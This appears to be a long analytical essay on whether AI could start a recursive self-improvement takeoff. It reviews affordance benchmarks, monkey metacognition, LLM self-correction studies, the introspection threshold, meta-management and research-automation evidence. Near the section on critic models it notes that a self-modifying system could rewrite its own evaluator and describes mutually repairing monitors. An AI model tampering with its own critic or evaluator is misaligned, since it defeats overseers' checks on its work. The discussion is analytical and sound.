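Language models had not learned to control a body in such an arena, but their training text included a great deal about walls and ramps. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with commands to move a given distance or turn by a given angle, and it could also write down its reasoning. All three models completed some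 of the tasks without special training, but the children outperformed them.

The harness probably accounts for some of the difference. A child watches the screen and steers continuously, but the models got no new picture until their commands had finished. If a model commanded the body to go forward 20 units, momentum carried it slightly further, and the model couldn't correct its course on the way. A child would also do worse if they couldn't see the screen during each move.

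These models were also from 2024, and AI has since improved so quickly at ARC-AGI-3 that an old failure on an interactive test is weak evidence about current models. But ARC-AGI-3's coloured grids don't involve momentum or a body that might be too big for a gap, so success there doesn't show that a current model would beat the children at Animal-AI.

### Affordance tests for vision models

*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that take both pictures and text on 2,000 questions about what people can do with the things in a picture. Some questions concern lasting properties, such as shape and material. Others concern possibilities that change with time, culture or the person involved. For instance, a pushchair can seat a baby but not an adult. A further group uses misleading objects, such as a pillow that looks like a fire hydrant.

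| Type of question | People (worst to best) | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting properties | 82–86% | 15% | 2% |
| Misleading objects | 84–87% | 70% | 45% |
| Changes over time | 81–84% | 13% | 1% |
| Differences between cultures | 79–85% | 25% | 1% |
| Differences between individuals | 76–82% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| **All questions** | **81–85%** | **18%** | **6%** |

Two features of the test exaggerate the gap between the best model and people. First, most questions have several correct options, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and nothing else. Suppose a question has five options and a model judges each one correctly 71% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right 0.71⁵ = 18% of the time, which is the best model's overall score. A person who scores 83% under the same rule judges about 96% of the options correctly. On this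 rough calculation, the gap per option is between 71% and 96%, which is much smaller but still large.

Second, the question writers revised their questions until a model got them wrong, so low scores were partly built into the test. People still answered more than 80% correctly, so the revisions didn't make the questions unfair to them. The benchmark shows that in 2025 it was easy to find simple questions about affordances that the best models got wrong, but not how often a model would make mistakes in an ordinary kitchen.

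The low scores on differences between individuals are the most relevant to Gibson's idea, because those questions are about what an object offers to a particular body. Warren's participants made this kind of judgment whenever they looked at a step. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, answered only 4% of these benchmark questions correctly.

More recent research has focused more narrowly on finding the part of an object that allows a given action. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods often confuse an object's seat, which allows sitting, with its handle, which allows pushing. It proposes locating the right part with a general vision-language model not specially trained for the task. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) helps explain why this might work.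 It finds that the vision models best at marking out usable parts represent objects as sets of parts, and that image-generating models have learned to link verbs to regions of an object. Models built for other purposes therefore already contain much of the necessary information.

Linking "push" to a handle is thus becoming tractable, but affordances in Gibson's sense also depend on the perceiver's body. The earlier methods learned from photographs of people using things, so they learned what objects allow human bodies to do. Gibson notes that a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. A robot whose gripper opens to four inches can't grasp either, but a system that has learned from photographs of people may still mark the smaller cube as graspable. Developers are now building affordance perception into the models that control robots, as in *AffordanceVLA* (2026). A robot can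 try to grasp the cube and fail, which gives it feedback that a model answering questions about photographs lacks.

### Planning from text alone

A language model can write a sensible plan for cleaning a kitchen it has never seen, even though a system that can't see or touch anything should be missing something important if perceiving affordances is part of intelligence. Mecattaf and colleagues describe a benchmark of such knowledge with a written question about how to make an outdoor pillow. The options are to blow into a bin bag or a tin can and then tie it with a rubber band. A model can choose the bag because people have written a great deal about bags and cans.

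This is a counterexample to the claim that all planning requires perception. But the model does well because people had already perceived the affordances and written them down. Their descriptions cover typical objects and typical bodies, so the plan is likely to fail if the bag has a hole in it or the sponge is on a shelf the robot can't reach. Roboticists have used language models to write high-level plans for robots to carry out, and such a system needs something besides the text to establish whether the robot can perform the next step in its current surroundings. Deep Blue similarly depended on its programmers, who gave it the rules that determine which moves are possible. It could not consider anything off the board, such as the power cord in the cartoon about Kasparov.

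It seems reasonable to say that a model working on software also perceives affordances, since it has to notice which files it can change and which commands will run. But extending the idea this way could make the claim empty, because if every successful action counts as proof that the system perceived an affordance, no successful system could lack the ability.

Warren's comparison of people with different leg lengths on the same stairs suggests a way to test the claim. A researcher could give a model the same task several times with different tools or permissions, without pointing out the difference. If the model can no longer edit a file directly, it should plan another route before it has failed several times. If it writes the same plan every time, it is relying on what usually works, as Betty may have done. A model that adapts its plan can perceive what a situation allows, even if it has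 no physical experience.

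## Self-correction and multiple control systems

A model that perceives what a situation allows will still make mistakes. Suppose a program it has written crashes, the harness returns the error message, and the model repairs the fault. This is correction by outside feedback, because the model needed the message to detect that something was wrong. If the model rereads the program before running it and finds the fault, it has detected its own error. If it also finds that it keeps getting dates wrong and uses a tested library for them from then on, it has changed the method that produced the errors.

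Strictly, self-correction means that a system finds and repairs errors without being told of them, though people also use the term for repairs made after outside feedback and for changes to the method that produced the error. The distinction matters for takeoff because outside feedback in AI research can be slow. Changing the method matters most for recursive self-improvement, because repairing one program does not improve the next one.

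### Monkeys that can decline a memory test

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) gave two male monkeys a way to show, without words, whether they remembered something. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, was tested on picking it out from several. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could first choose between taking the test and declining it for a less attractive but guaranteed food. On the other third, it had to take the test.

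Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It will get 60% + 40% × ¼ = 70% of the forced tests right. It will also get 70% of its chosen tests right if it declines tests at random, but all of them right if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. Higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones therefore suggests that the monkey can tell whether it remembers.

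Hampton's monkeys passed this test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an arctic fox, reports that when he lengthened the delay, the monkeys' memory got worse and they declined more tests. But they remained accurate when they could choose whether to take the test.

Some psychologists think associative learning can explain such results. A monkey could learn that long waits usually end in failure and decline tests after them, or it could learn to avoid tests that look difficult. The length of the wait and the appearance of the test are public cues, which an onlooker could use just as well as the monkey. Brown, Templer and Hampton (2016), in *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*, contrast public cues with private ones, such as a feeling of uncertainty.

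The length of the delay can't explain why a monkey does better on chosen tests than on forced ones with the same delay. The look of the test can't explain a choice made before the test appears, so Hampton (2019) gives more weight to judgments made in advance. But other public cues can vary from trial to trial. For example, a monkey might have learned that it tends to do badly on the test if it was looking away when the picture appeared.

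Researchers can rule out such explanations by changing the task after training, because a habit tied to one cue shouldn't carry over to tests without that cue. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, did this with six monkeys and concluded that they were monitoring their memories. Brown, in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, found only "provisional evidence" that monkeys use a private cue for both perceptual and memory tasks. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) reported that six monkeys judged their memories accurately both before and during the test.

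Monkeys also misjudge their memories. In *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, Beran and Friedlein found that monkeys did not lower their bets on pictures they remembered less well. The paper also describes a 2017 experiment in which monkeys bet more on pictures that were easier to see but no easier to remember. People make similar mistakes. Monkeys probably have some private information about their own memories, but they seem to combine it with cues that can mislead them.

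Declining a test avoids an error without correcting one. Betting on an answer after giving it is closer to detecting an error. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, also described in the fox study, monkeys tried to pick out a picture they had seen earlier, then chose between a risky bet on their answer and a small certain reward. They took the risky bet more often when they had answered correctly. Monkeys also look for more information when they don't know something, which is a step towards self-correction. None of these experiments shows a monkey finding a better way to memorise pictures.

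### When reviewing an answer makes it worse

Language models can correct an answer as well as flag it as uncertain, but early attempts at self-correction often failed. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled to find their mistakes, and their answers sometimes got worse.

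A review can do harm because it may replace correct answers too. If a model gets a share *p* of its answers right at first, then fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*f* − *ps*

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then reviews its answers, fixing a fifth of the wrong ones and spoiling a tenth of the right ones. It gains 4 percentage points and loses 8, so it ends up at 76%. To improve its score, it would have to fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy, and at 95% it would have to be more than 19.

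The models Huang and colleagues tested are now obsolete, and their result doesn't show why the models failed. A model may not know enough to recognise an error, or it may know enough but not check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the experimenter inserts that sentence into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently knows enough to recognise the error.

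Tsui's measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer after 60% of users' errors but only 21% of its own, its blind spot is 65%, because its success rate is 65% lower on its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty solutions to mathematical problems.

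The blind spot nearly disappeared when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error. The models did almost as well as their counterparts trained to reason before answering. The figures are the average accuracy across Tsui's three sets of problems:

| Model without reasoning | Unaided | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
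| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In the ordinary instruction data he examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind, because people prefer polished answers. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so self-correction seems to transfer between subjects.

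Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some corrected themselves slightly more often than they corrected the user. But this doesn't mean that they find most of their own errors. Every reply in Tsui's main test contained an error, so the test couldn't show whether "Wait" also leads models to change correct answers to wrong ones. In ordinary use, most answers may be right. The inserted errors were also ones that the model might never have made. Tsui ran another test using errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these were put in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

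A model's own errors are harder for it to catch because whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning models reflected on a wrong belief and became more committed to it. Reasoning training has largely solved the problem of models not trying to correct errors they could correct, but it has done less for errors they can't recognise.

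The dispute about private cues has also reappeared with language models. Zhang and colleagues describe one study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that an observer lacked. Another study, of 21 models, found that models predicted their own judgments of grammar no better than those of a similar model. A model's statement that it is unsure may only repeat what people write in such situations.

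### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues think a lack of self-knowledge could be a barrier to recursive self-improvement. They start from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living creatures can have offspring at least as complex as they are. Von Neumann suspected that below a critical level of complexity, each generation would be simpler than the last.

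To show that a machine could reach that level, he designed one that copies itself. It has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints, and a controller. The machine's own blueprint describes all three parts. The controller first has the copier make two copies of this blueprint. The constructor then uses one to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other to the new machine. The blueprint doesn't need to describe itself, because the machine copies it as well as reading it.

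Programs can do the same. A program called a *quine* prints its own source code, and the shortest ones fit on one line. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result. For every computable rule *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), its own transformed version. In effect, a program can use its own source code as data.

Zhang and colleagues use this to define an introspective self-improving program. It runs a simulation of itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and writes a modified version of itself:

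*e*′ = *M*(*V*(*f*_T(*e*)))

Here *f*_T simulates the program *e* for at most *T* steps, *V* evaluates the simulation, and *M* writes the successor, *e*′, which then repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this kind of design. They call the point at which a system has such a design the *introspection threshold*, and find no evidence that current language models have reached it.

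They prove a narrower claim. Suppose a program can compute and carry out any change to any part of its own code, and nobody supplies it with a copy of that code. Then it must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for expanding the description. The proof has two steps:

1. A program that can make any change can also make an empty one. The result is a complete copy of the program, so the program must be able to produce its whole source code.
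2. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself along with anything else. The program must therefore store a more compact description and reconstruct the full code from it.

The proof seems sound, but it doesn't establish a barrier to takeoff. One reason is that the required design is easy to build. Even a one-line quine contains a description of itself and the means to expand it. To prove that their design lets a program reach any other program, Zhang and colleagues use an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that steps through all possible texts in order. Such a program would eventually write out a highly capable successor, but it couldn't distinguish that successor from useless programs. The hard part of self-improvement is choosing good changes, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that. Zhang and colleagues accept that their design doesn't guarantee better performance.

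The theorem also concerns programs that can change every part of themselves, but improvement may not require that. People have improved their research methods for centuries without a complete description of the brain. Zhang and colleagues reply, in effect, that partial self-modification will run out of things to improve, and give the example of the Gödel Agent, which rewrites the code around a language model but can't change the model itself. That is a fair worry about the Gödel Agent, but a model doing AI research can write the training code for its successor without changing any of its own parts, just as Good's machine would design a better machine.

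The least realistic assumption is that nobody gives the system its own code. An AI company stores its models' weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and could give an AI agent access to them. Such an agent isn't fully autonomous by Zhang and colleagues' definition. But forecasters want to know how fast AI will improve, and an agent that gets its weights from a company server needn't be slower than one with an internal blueprint. It also doesn't have to read all the weights, which Zhang and colleagues note are far too many to fit in a model's input. Human engineers improve models without reading the weights, by training a new version and testing it.

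Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for their concern when it comes to testing. They report that when models refine their own text, the gains stop after a few rounds, and that systems which rewrite their own code still rely on benchmarks chosen by people. They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether a change is an improvement. This limit applies equally to human engineers, who manage by testing a limited number of cases. The AI systems lack a reliable way to judge their own changes, as did Huang and colleagues' models.

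### Why a mind might have several controllers

A judge of this kind is a control system that acts on other control systems. Many researchers think that animals, people and capable robots need several controllers anyway, because no single controller can be fast, flexible and reliable at once.

Most early robots built a model of their surroundings, made a plan and then carried it out, so a fault at any stage could stop the robot. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed running several layers of control at once, each connected to the sensors and motors. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places that it can see. A higher layer can override signals in the layers below, but those layers keep working without it, so if the third layer fails, the robot can still wander and avoid obstacles.

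In Brooks's design, the engineer decides in advance which layer can override which. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that brains choose between two controllers case by case, by comparing how uncertain each one is. A *habitual* controller stores a value for each action, based on how well it has worked before. It acts quickly but adjusts slowly. A *goal-directed* controller works out where each action will lead and how desirable the result is now. It can adjust at once, but the calculation is so laborious that a brain has to cut it short.

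Their theory explains the results of a well-known experiment. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses the lever when no food comes out. Rats with moderate training press much less, but those with very long training often keep pressing.

A simplified example shows how uncertainty produces the switch. Suppose the habitual controller's estimate is an average of *n* past rewards, with a likely error of 2/√*n*. The planning controller's estimate has a likely error of 0.4, because the brain always stops the calculation early. The controller with the smaller likely error controls behavior.

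| Lever presses so far | Likely error of habit | Likely error of planning | Controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Goal-directed |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Either |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Habitual |

In the full theory, planning is also uncertain at first, because the rat doesn't yet know what its actions lead to. But planning makes better use of limited experience, so it still tends to control the rat's behavior early in training.

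After 100 presses, habit controls the rat's behavior and usually leads to the right action. When the food loses its appeal, the stored value of pressing becomes wrong, but its estimated uncertainty stays low, so the rat keeps pressing. Choosing the more certain controller works only when certainty is a good guide to being right, which it isn't in this case. The monkeys made a similar mistake when they bet more on pictures that were easier to see.

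### Meta-management

Sloman's account has more levels. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) argues that it is often easier to add a second mechanism that watches a controller and adjusts it than to design one controller for every circumstance. Otherwise each part of the system would have to keep checking whether it was still the right one for the job. He describes a mind with three broad layers:

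- *Reactive* processes respond directly to what is happening, as when a driver brakes because the car in front has braked.
- *Deliberative* processes represent things that haven't happened yet and compare them, as when the driver plans a route around a traffic jam.
- *Meta-management* monitors and redirects the other processes, as when the driver realises that planning the route is distracting them from the road and decides to pull over.

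Sloman adds alarms, which quickly detect an emergency and interrupt whatever else is going on. Since fast detection is often crude, alarms sometimes go off when there is no emergency or fail to go off when there is one. Meta-management can learn when to let them interrupt.

The meta-management layer connects self-correction with multiple control systems. To change the method that produced an error, a system has to observe its method as well as its output, and be able to switch to a different one. For example, a student uses meta-management when they notice that they always make mistakes doing sums in their head and start using paper, rather than just correcting each answer.

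By this standard, choosing between habit and planning is a very simple form of meta-management. The brain monitors how uncertain each controller is and switches between them, but this doesn't improve either one. Hampton's monkeys also showed some monitoring and control, since the state of their memory affected whether they took a test. A reasoning model that writes "Wait" and tries another approach goes further, because it changes its method in the middle of a problem. But unless it stores what it learned, it will start the next problem with the same approach as before.

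Sloman regards introspection as a kind of perception, which can be mistaken like any other. We can't be wrong about how our thinking seems to us, but that is true only in the trivial sense that a voltmeter can't be wrong about what voltage it reports.

### Beaudoin's definition of intelligence

Sloman took the term meta-management from his doctoral student Luc Beaudoin, who now argues that intelligence is a matter of how a mind is organised. In *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, Beaudoin (2026) distinguishes four ways to think about intelligence: as something a system has or lacks, as a quantity, as a profile of several abilities, or as a property of an *architecture*, the arrangement of mechanisms that produces behaviour. He accepts that the first three are useful and doesn't dismiss IQ, but thinks they describe performance without explaining it.

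Beaudoin supports this with an example of two systems that score equally well on a planning task but work in different ways. One represents several possible futures, weighs them against competing concerns, and revises its plan when circumstances change. The other produces its answers from learned statistical patterns.

Beaudoin also thinks that some differences between minds are differences in kind. In a shorter essay, *Beyond “Is AI Intelligent?”* (2026), he compares a system that can schedule its own deliberation with one that deliberates only when prompted. The second has no scheduling mechanism, so it makes little sense to give it a low score for scheduling. Similarly, he argues that people who form excellent plans but don't remember them at the right moment won't behave intelligently over months, however well they do on an hour-long planning test.

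A forecaster can reply that only behaviour matters. If an AI designs better AI systems, takeoff can proceed whether it plans like a person or relies on statistical patterns. Concluding from Deep Blue's architecture that it wasn't really planning would not have helped anyone predict whether it would beat Kasparov.

That is a good reply if the question is what a system can do now. But a forecast is about behaviour nobody has seen yet, and two systems with the same score can behave differently when conditions change. In Beaudoin's example, the system that represents possible futures will probably cope better with an unfamiliar obstacle, so it helps to know how each system works as well as how it scores.

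Arguments from architecture can also mislead, because it is easy to describe the wrong system. Zhang and colleagues note that a standard language model does only a fixed amount of computation each time it processes its input, so it can't repeat a step as often as a problem might require. But a model that writes down its intermediate steps and reads them back partly overcomes this limit. A forecast based only on the model's architecture would have missed what it could do when it reasoned at length.

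The two positions overlap because Beaudoin treats behaviour as evidence about architecture, and a forecaster who wants to extrapolate needs tests that reveal hidden differences. Tsui's test does this by comparing how the same model handles the same error in two situations. It exposed a weakness that an ordinary mathematics score would have hidden, without anyone looking inside the model. Forecasters can use theories of architecture to choose tests without defining intelligence by architecture.

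### Which AI systems have several control systems

A control system selects or adjusts behaviour based on a goal or signal, so even a thermostat counts as one. By this definition, a system has several control systems if its parts respond to different signals and each part can change what the whole system does. Many AI systems meet this condition, but fewer have anything like meta-management.

A harness counts as a control system only if it controls some of what the model does. Storing the model's notes isn't enough, even though it can greatly affect the model's score. A harness that runs tests and sends the model back to work until they pass does count, because it responds to the results and can make the model continue after it marks the task as finished. However, this harness follows a fixed rule and doesn't examine how the model works. The Gödel Agent comes closer to meta-management, since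 its model can rewrite the code that controls it.

A critic model, which reviews another model's work, is a second controller only if its verdict can stop or redirect the first model. Tsui suggests that passing work from one model to another could reduce the blind spot, because the second model receives the first model's error as input instead of producing it itself. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. If the first model gets 10% of its answers wrong, a critic that catches 80% of those errors leaves 2% of the answers wrong. If the critic is a copy of the same model and catches only 10.8% of the errors, the top of Tsui's range, 8.9% of the answers are still wrong, before counting any correct answers it changes to incorrect ones.

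A critic performs meta-management if, for example, it flags that the first model has tried the same approach five times and should try another, and the first model then changes course. Only marking answers right or wrong isn't enough. It may also matter whether the system can tamper with its critic. Zhang and colleagues point out that a program able to rewrite all its code can also rewrite its own evaluator. Sloman describes a security system, built by his student Catriona Kennedy, in which several monitors check one another and the main program and repair any that have been altered, so an intruder would have to disable all the monitors at once to go unnoticed.

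Some robots use a slow model to interpret the scene and a fast one to move the limbs. If the slow model sets eight targets a second and the fast one sends 200 commands a second to the motors, the fast one sends 25 commands for each target. The two models are separate control systems because the fast one responds to changes that the slow one hasn't yet processed. They resemble Brooks's layers more closely if the robot still avoids collisions when the slow model stalls. The robot has meta-management only if something also monitors how well the two models are working and can change how they work.

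Counting models can be misleading because one network can work in two ways. Qwen3, one of the models Tsui tested, can answer immediately or reason first, and it had the blind spot only when it answered immediately. The two modes look somewhat like habit and planning, but the experimenter chose the mode in Tsui's tests, whereas in Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory the brain itself chooses between habit and planning.

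## Whether self-improving AI needs what benchmarks leave out

The sufficiency argument is that an AI system could start a takeoff if it is good enough at building AI, whatever else it can't do. A takeoff requires AI that builds better AI, and that work consists of reading, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A system without meta-management might still speed up AI research, just as a person who can't ride a bicycle can design a better language model.

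Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Tom Davidson's view that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest AI innovations. A company whose AI matched one of them could run thousands or millions of copies.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI must first acquire all the abilities of an animal, since training a language model doesn't require climbing stairs or bending wire. But the argument treats skill at AI research as separate from noticing possibilities, catching mistakes and changing course. If research skill includes these abilities, the argument is still valid, but a system without them lacks the research skill it requires.

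The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls it almost the default story that superintelligence in every field will arrive shortly after companies automate AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues think these are more likely than broad ones to show self-sustaining acceleration in the near term. But they add that a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

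### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

The bottleneck argument grants that AI may become superb at most of AI research, and points to the work that is left. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which a team spends 80 on coding and analysis and 20 on choosing experiments and judging the results. If AI does the 80 days' work instantly, the project still takes 20 days, which is 5 times as fast. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times as fast.

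| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A takeoff could still happen, because a fivefold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into two. The limit can also rise. Once AI has eliminated the first 80 days of work, halving the other 20 doubles the speed, so a company has a strong reason to automate those next. The limit is permanent only if AI can never take over or speed up the work that remains.

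The same arithmetic applies to the AI systems that the research produces. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The computing power needed for training falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve uses nearly all of the computing power.

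Many AI researchers expect choosing and judging ideas to be the slow part of automating AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they usually expected ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and sceptics said the companies had investors to impress.

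The interviews took place in August and September 2025, when AI was much less capable, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each opinion is.

### When more experiments can replace better judgment

Amdahl's law assumes that fast work can't replace slow work, but sometimes it can. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas succeeds, but only one in fifty of an AI's. The researcher needs 5 experiments per success on average, and the AI needs 50. If an experiment costs $20, each success costs $1,000 with the AI and $100 with the researcher, and a company would gladly pay the extra $900 to avoid waiting for the researcher. If an experiment costs $1 million, the AI's poorer judgment adds $45 million to the cost of each success.

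The exchange also requires an easy way to recognise which attempt succeeded. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty lay in telling good ones from bad. Researchers can check whether a program trains faster by timing it. They have no similarly simple test for whether an idea makes models more creative, so fifty experiments may only produce fifty results that somebody has to interpret.

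Nobody knows how far labour and experiments can replace each other in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing, chips would be the bottleneck.

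### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the parts of research that most benchmarks omit. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't remember or look up the findings. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a certain kind of model becomes less accurate on new data.

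Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their rented machines. Nine of eleven colleagues asked beforehand had expected at least one agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. People intervened three times: to work around a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

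The agents did much worse at deciding what their results meant. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests. In the alarm project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that those signals fail, but he called generalizing from them "highly non-scientific".

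The two agents had been told to get criticism from other AI systems as they worked. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less rather than starting over with a new approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had spent months answering the same questions themselves, knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. However, a second run of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness failed in similar ways. Models newer than both have since been released, so the findings apply to mid-2026 and may already be out of date.

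Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development resembles these two projects. They cite several cases in which agents outperformed experts on automatically scored tasks, such as training a small language model faster. If progress at the leading companies comes mostly from thousands of such measurable improvements, the sufficiency argument may already have most of the support it needs. But agents' weak judgment is a serious bottleneck if progress depends on occasional new ideas whose value takes months to establish.

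### What the AI companies report

Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work, based on ratings made by the company's own models. If that figure is accurate, its effect alone would be modest, since removing 26 days from the 100-day project leaves 74, a speed-up of 1.35 times.

METR's October assessment suggests a larger effect. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, which would cut the 100-day project to 56 days. AI would then have to save about a quarter of the time on work that people still lead, in addition to removing 26 days. That saving is quite plausible,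 but METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't check.

OpenAI reported in September that among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. This figure is also self-reported, but OpenAI had little reason to invent such an unflattering result. It is hard to convert into a speed-up because it doesn't show how long the interventions took. A six-hour task can go 24 times faster if a person spends 15 minutes on it, but only three times faster if they spend two hours.

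Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgment is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's comparison of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is another figure reported by a company. It doesn't contradict the rejected papers, because a model may be good at choosing a project's next step and still fail to notice, after forty steps, that the project isn't worth continuing.

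### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

loop strength = *r* × *u* × *c*

- *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1.
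- *u* is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- *c* is how strongly the index responds to training efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. This requires *u* to exceed about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Equivalently, an AI advance that doubles training efficiency must also roughly double the research effort available for the next advance.

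To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The result depends heavily on which estimate is used.

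| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |

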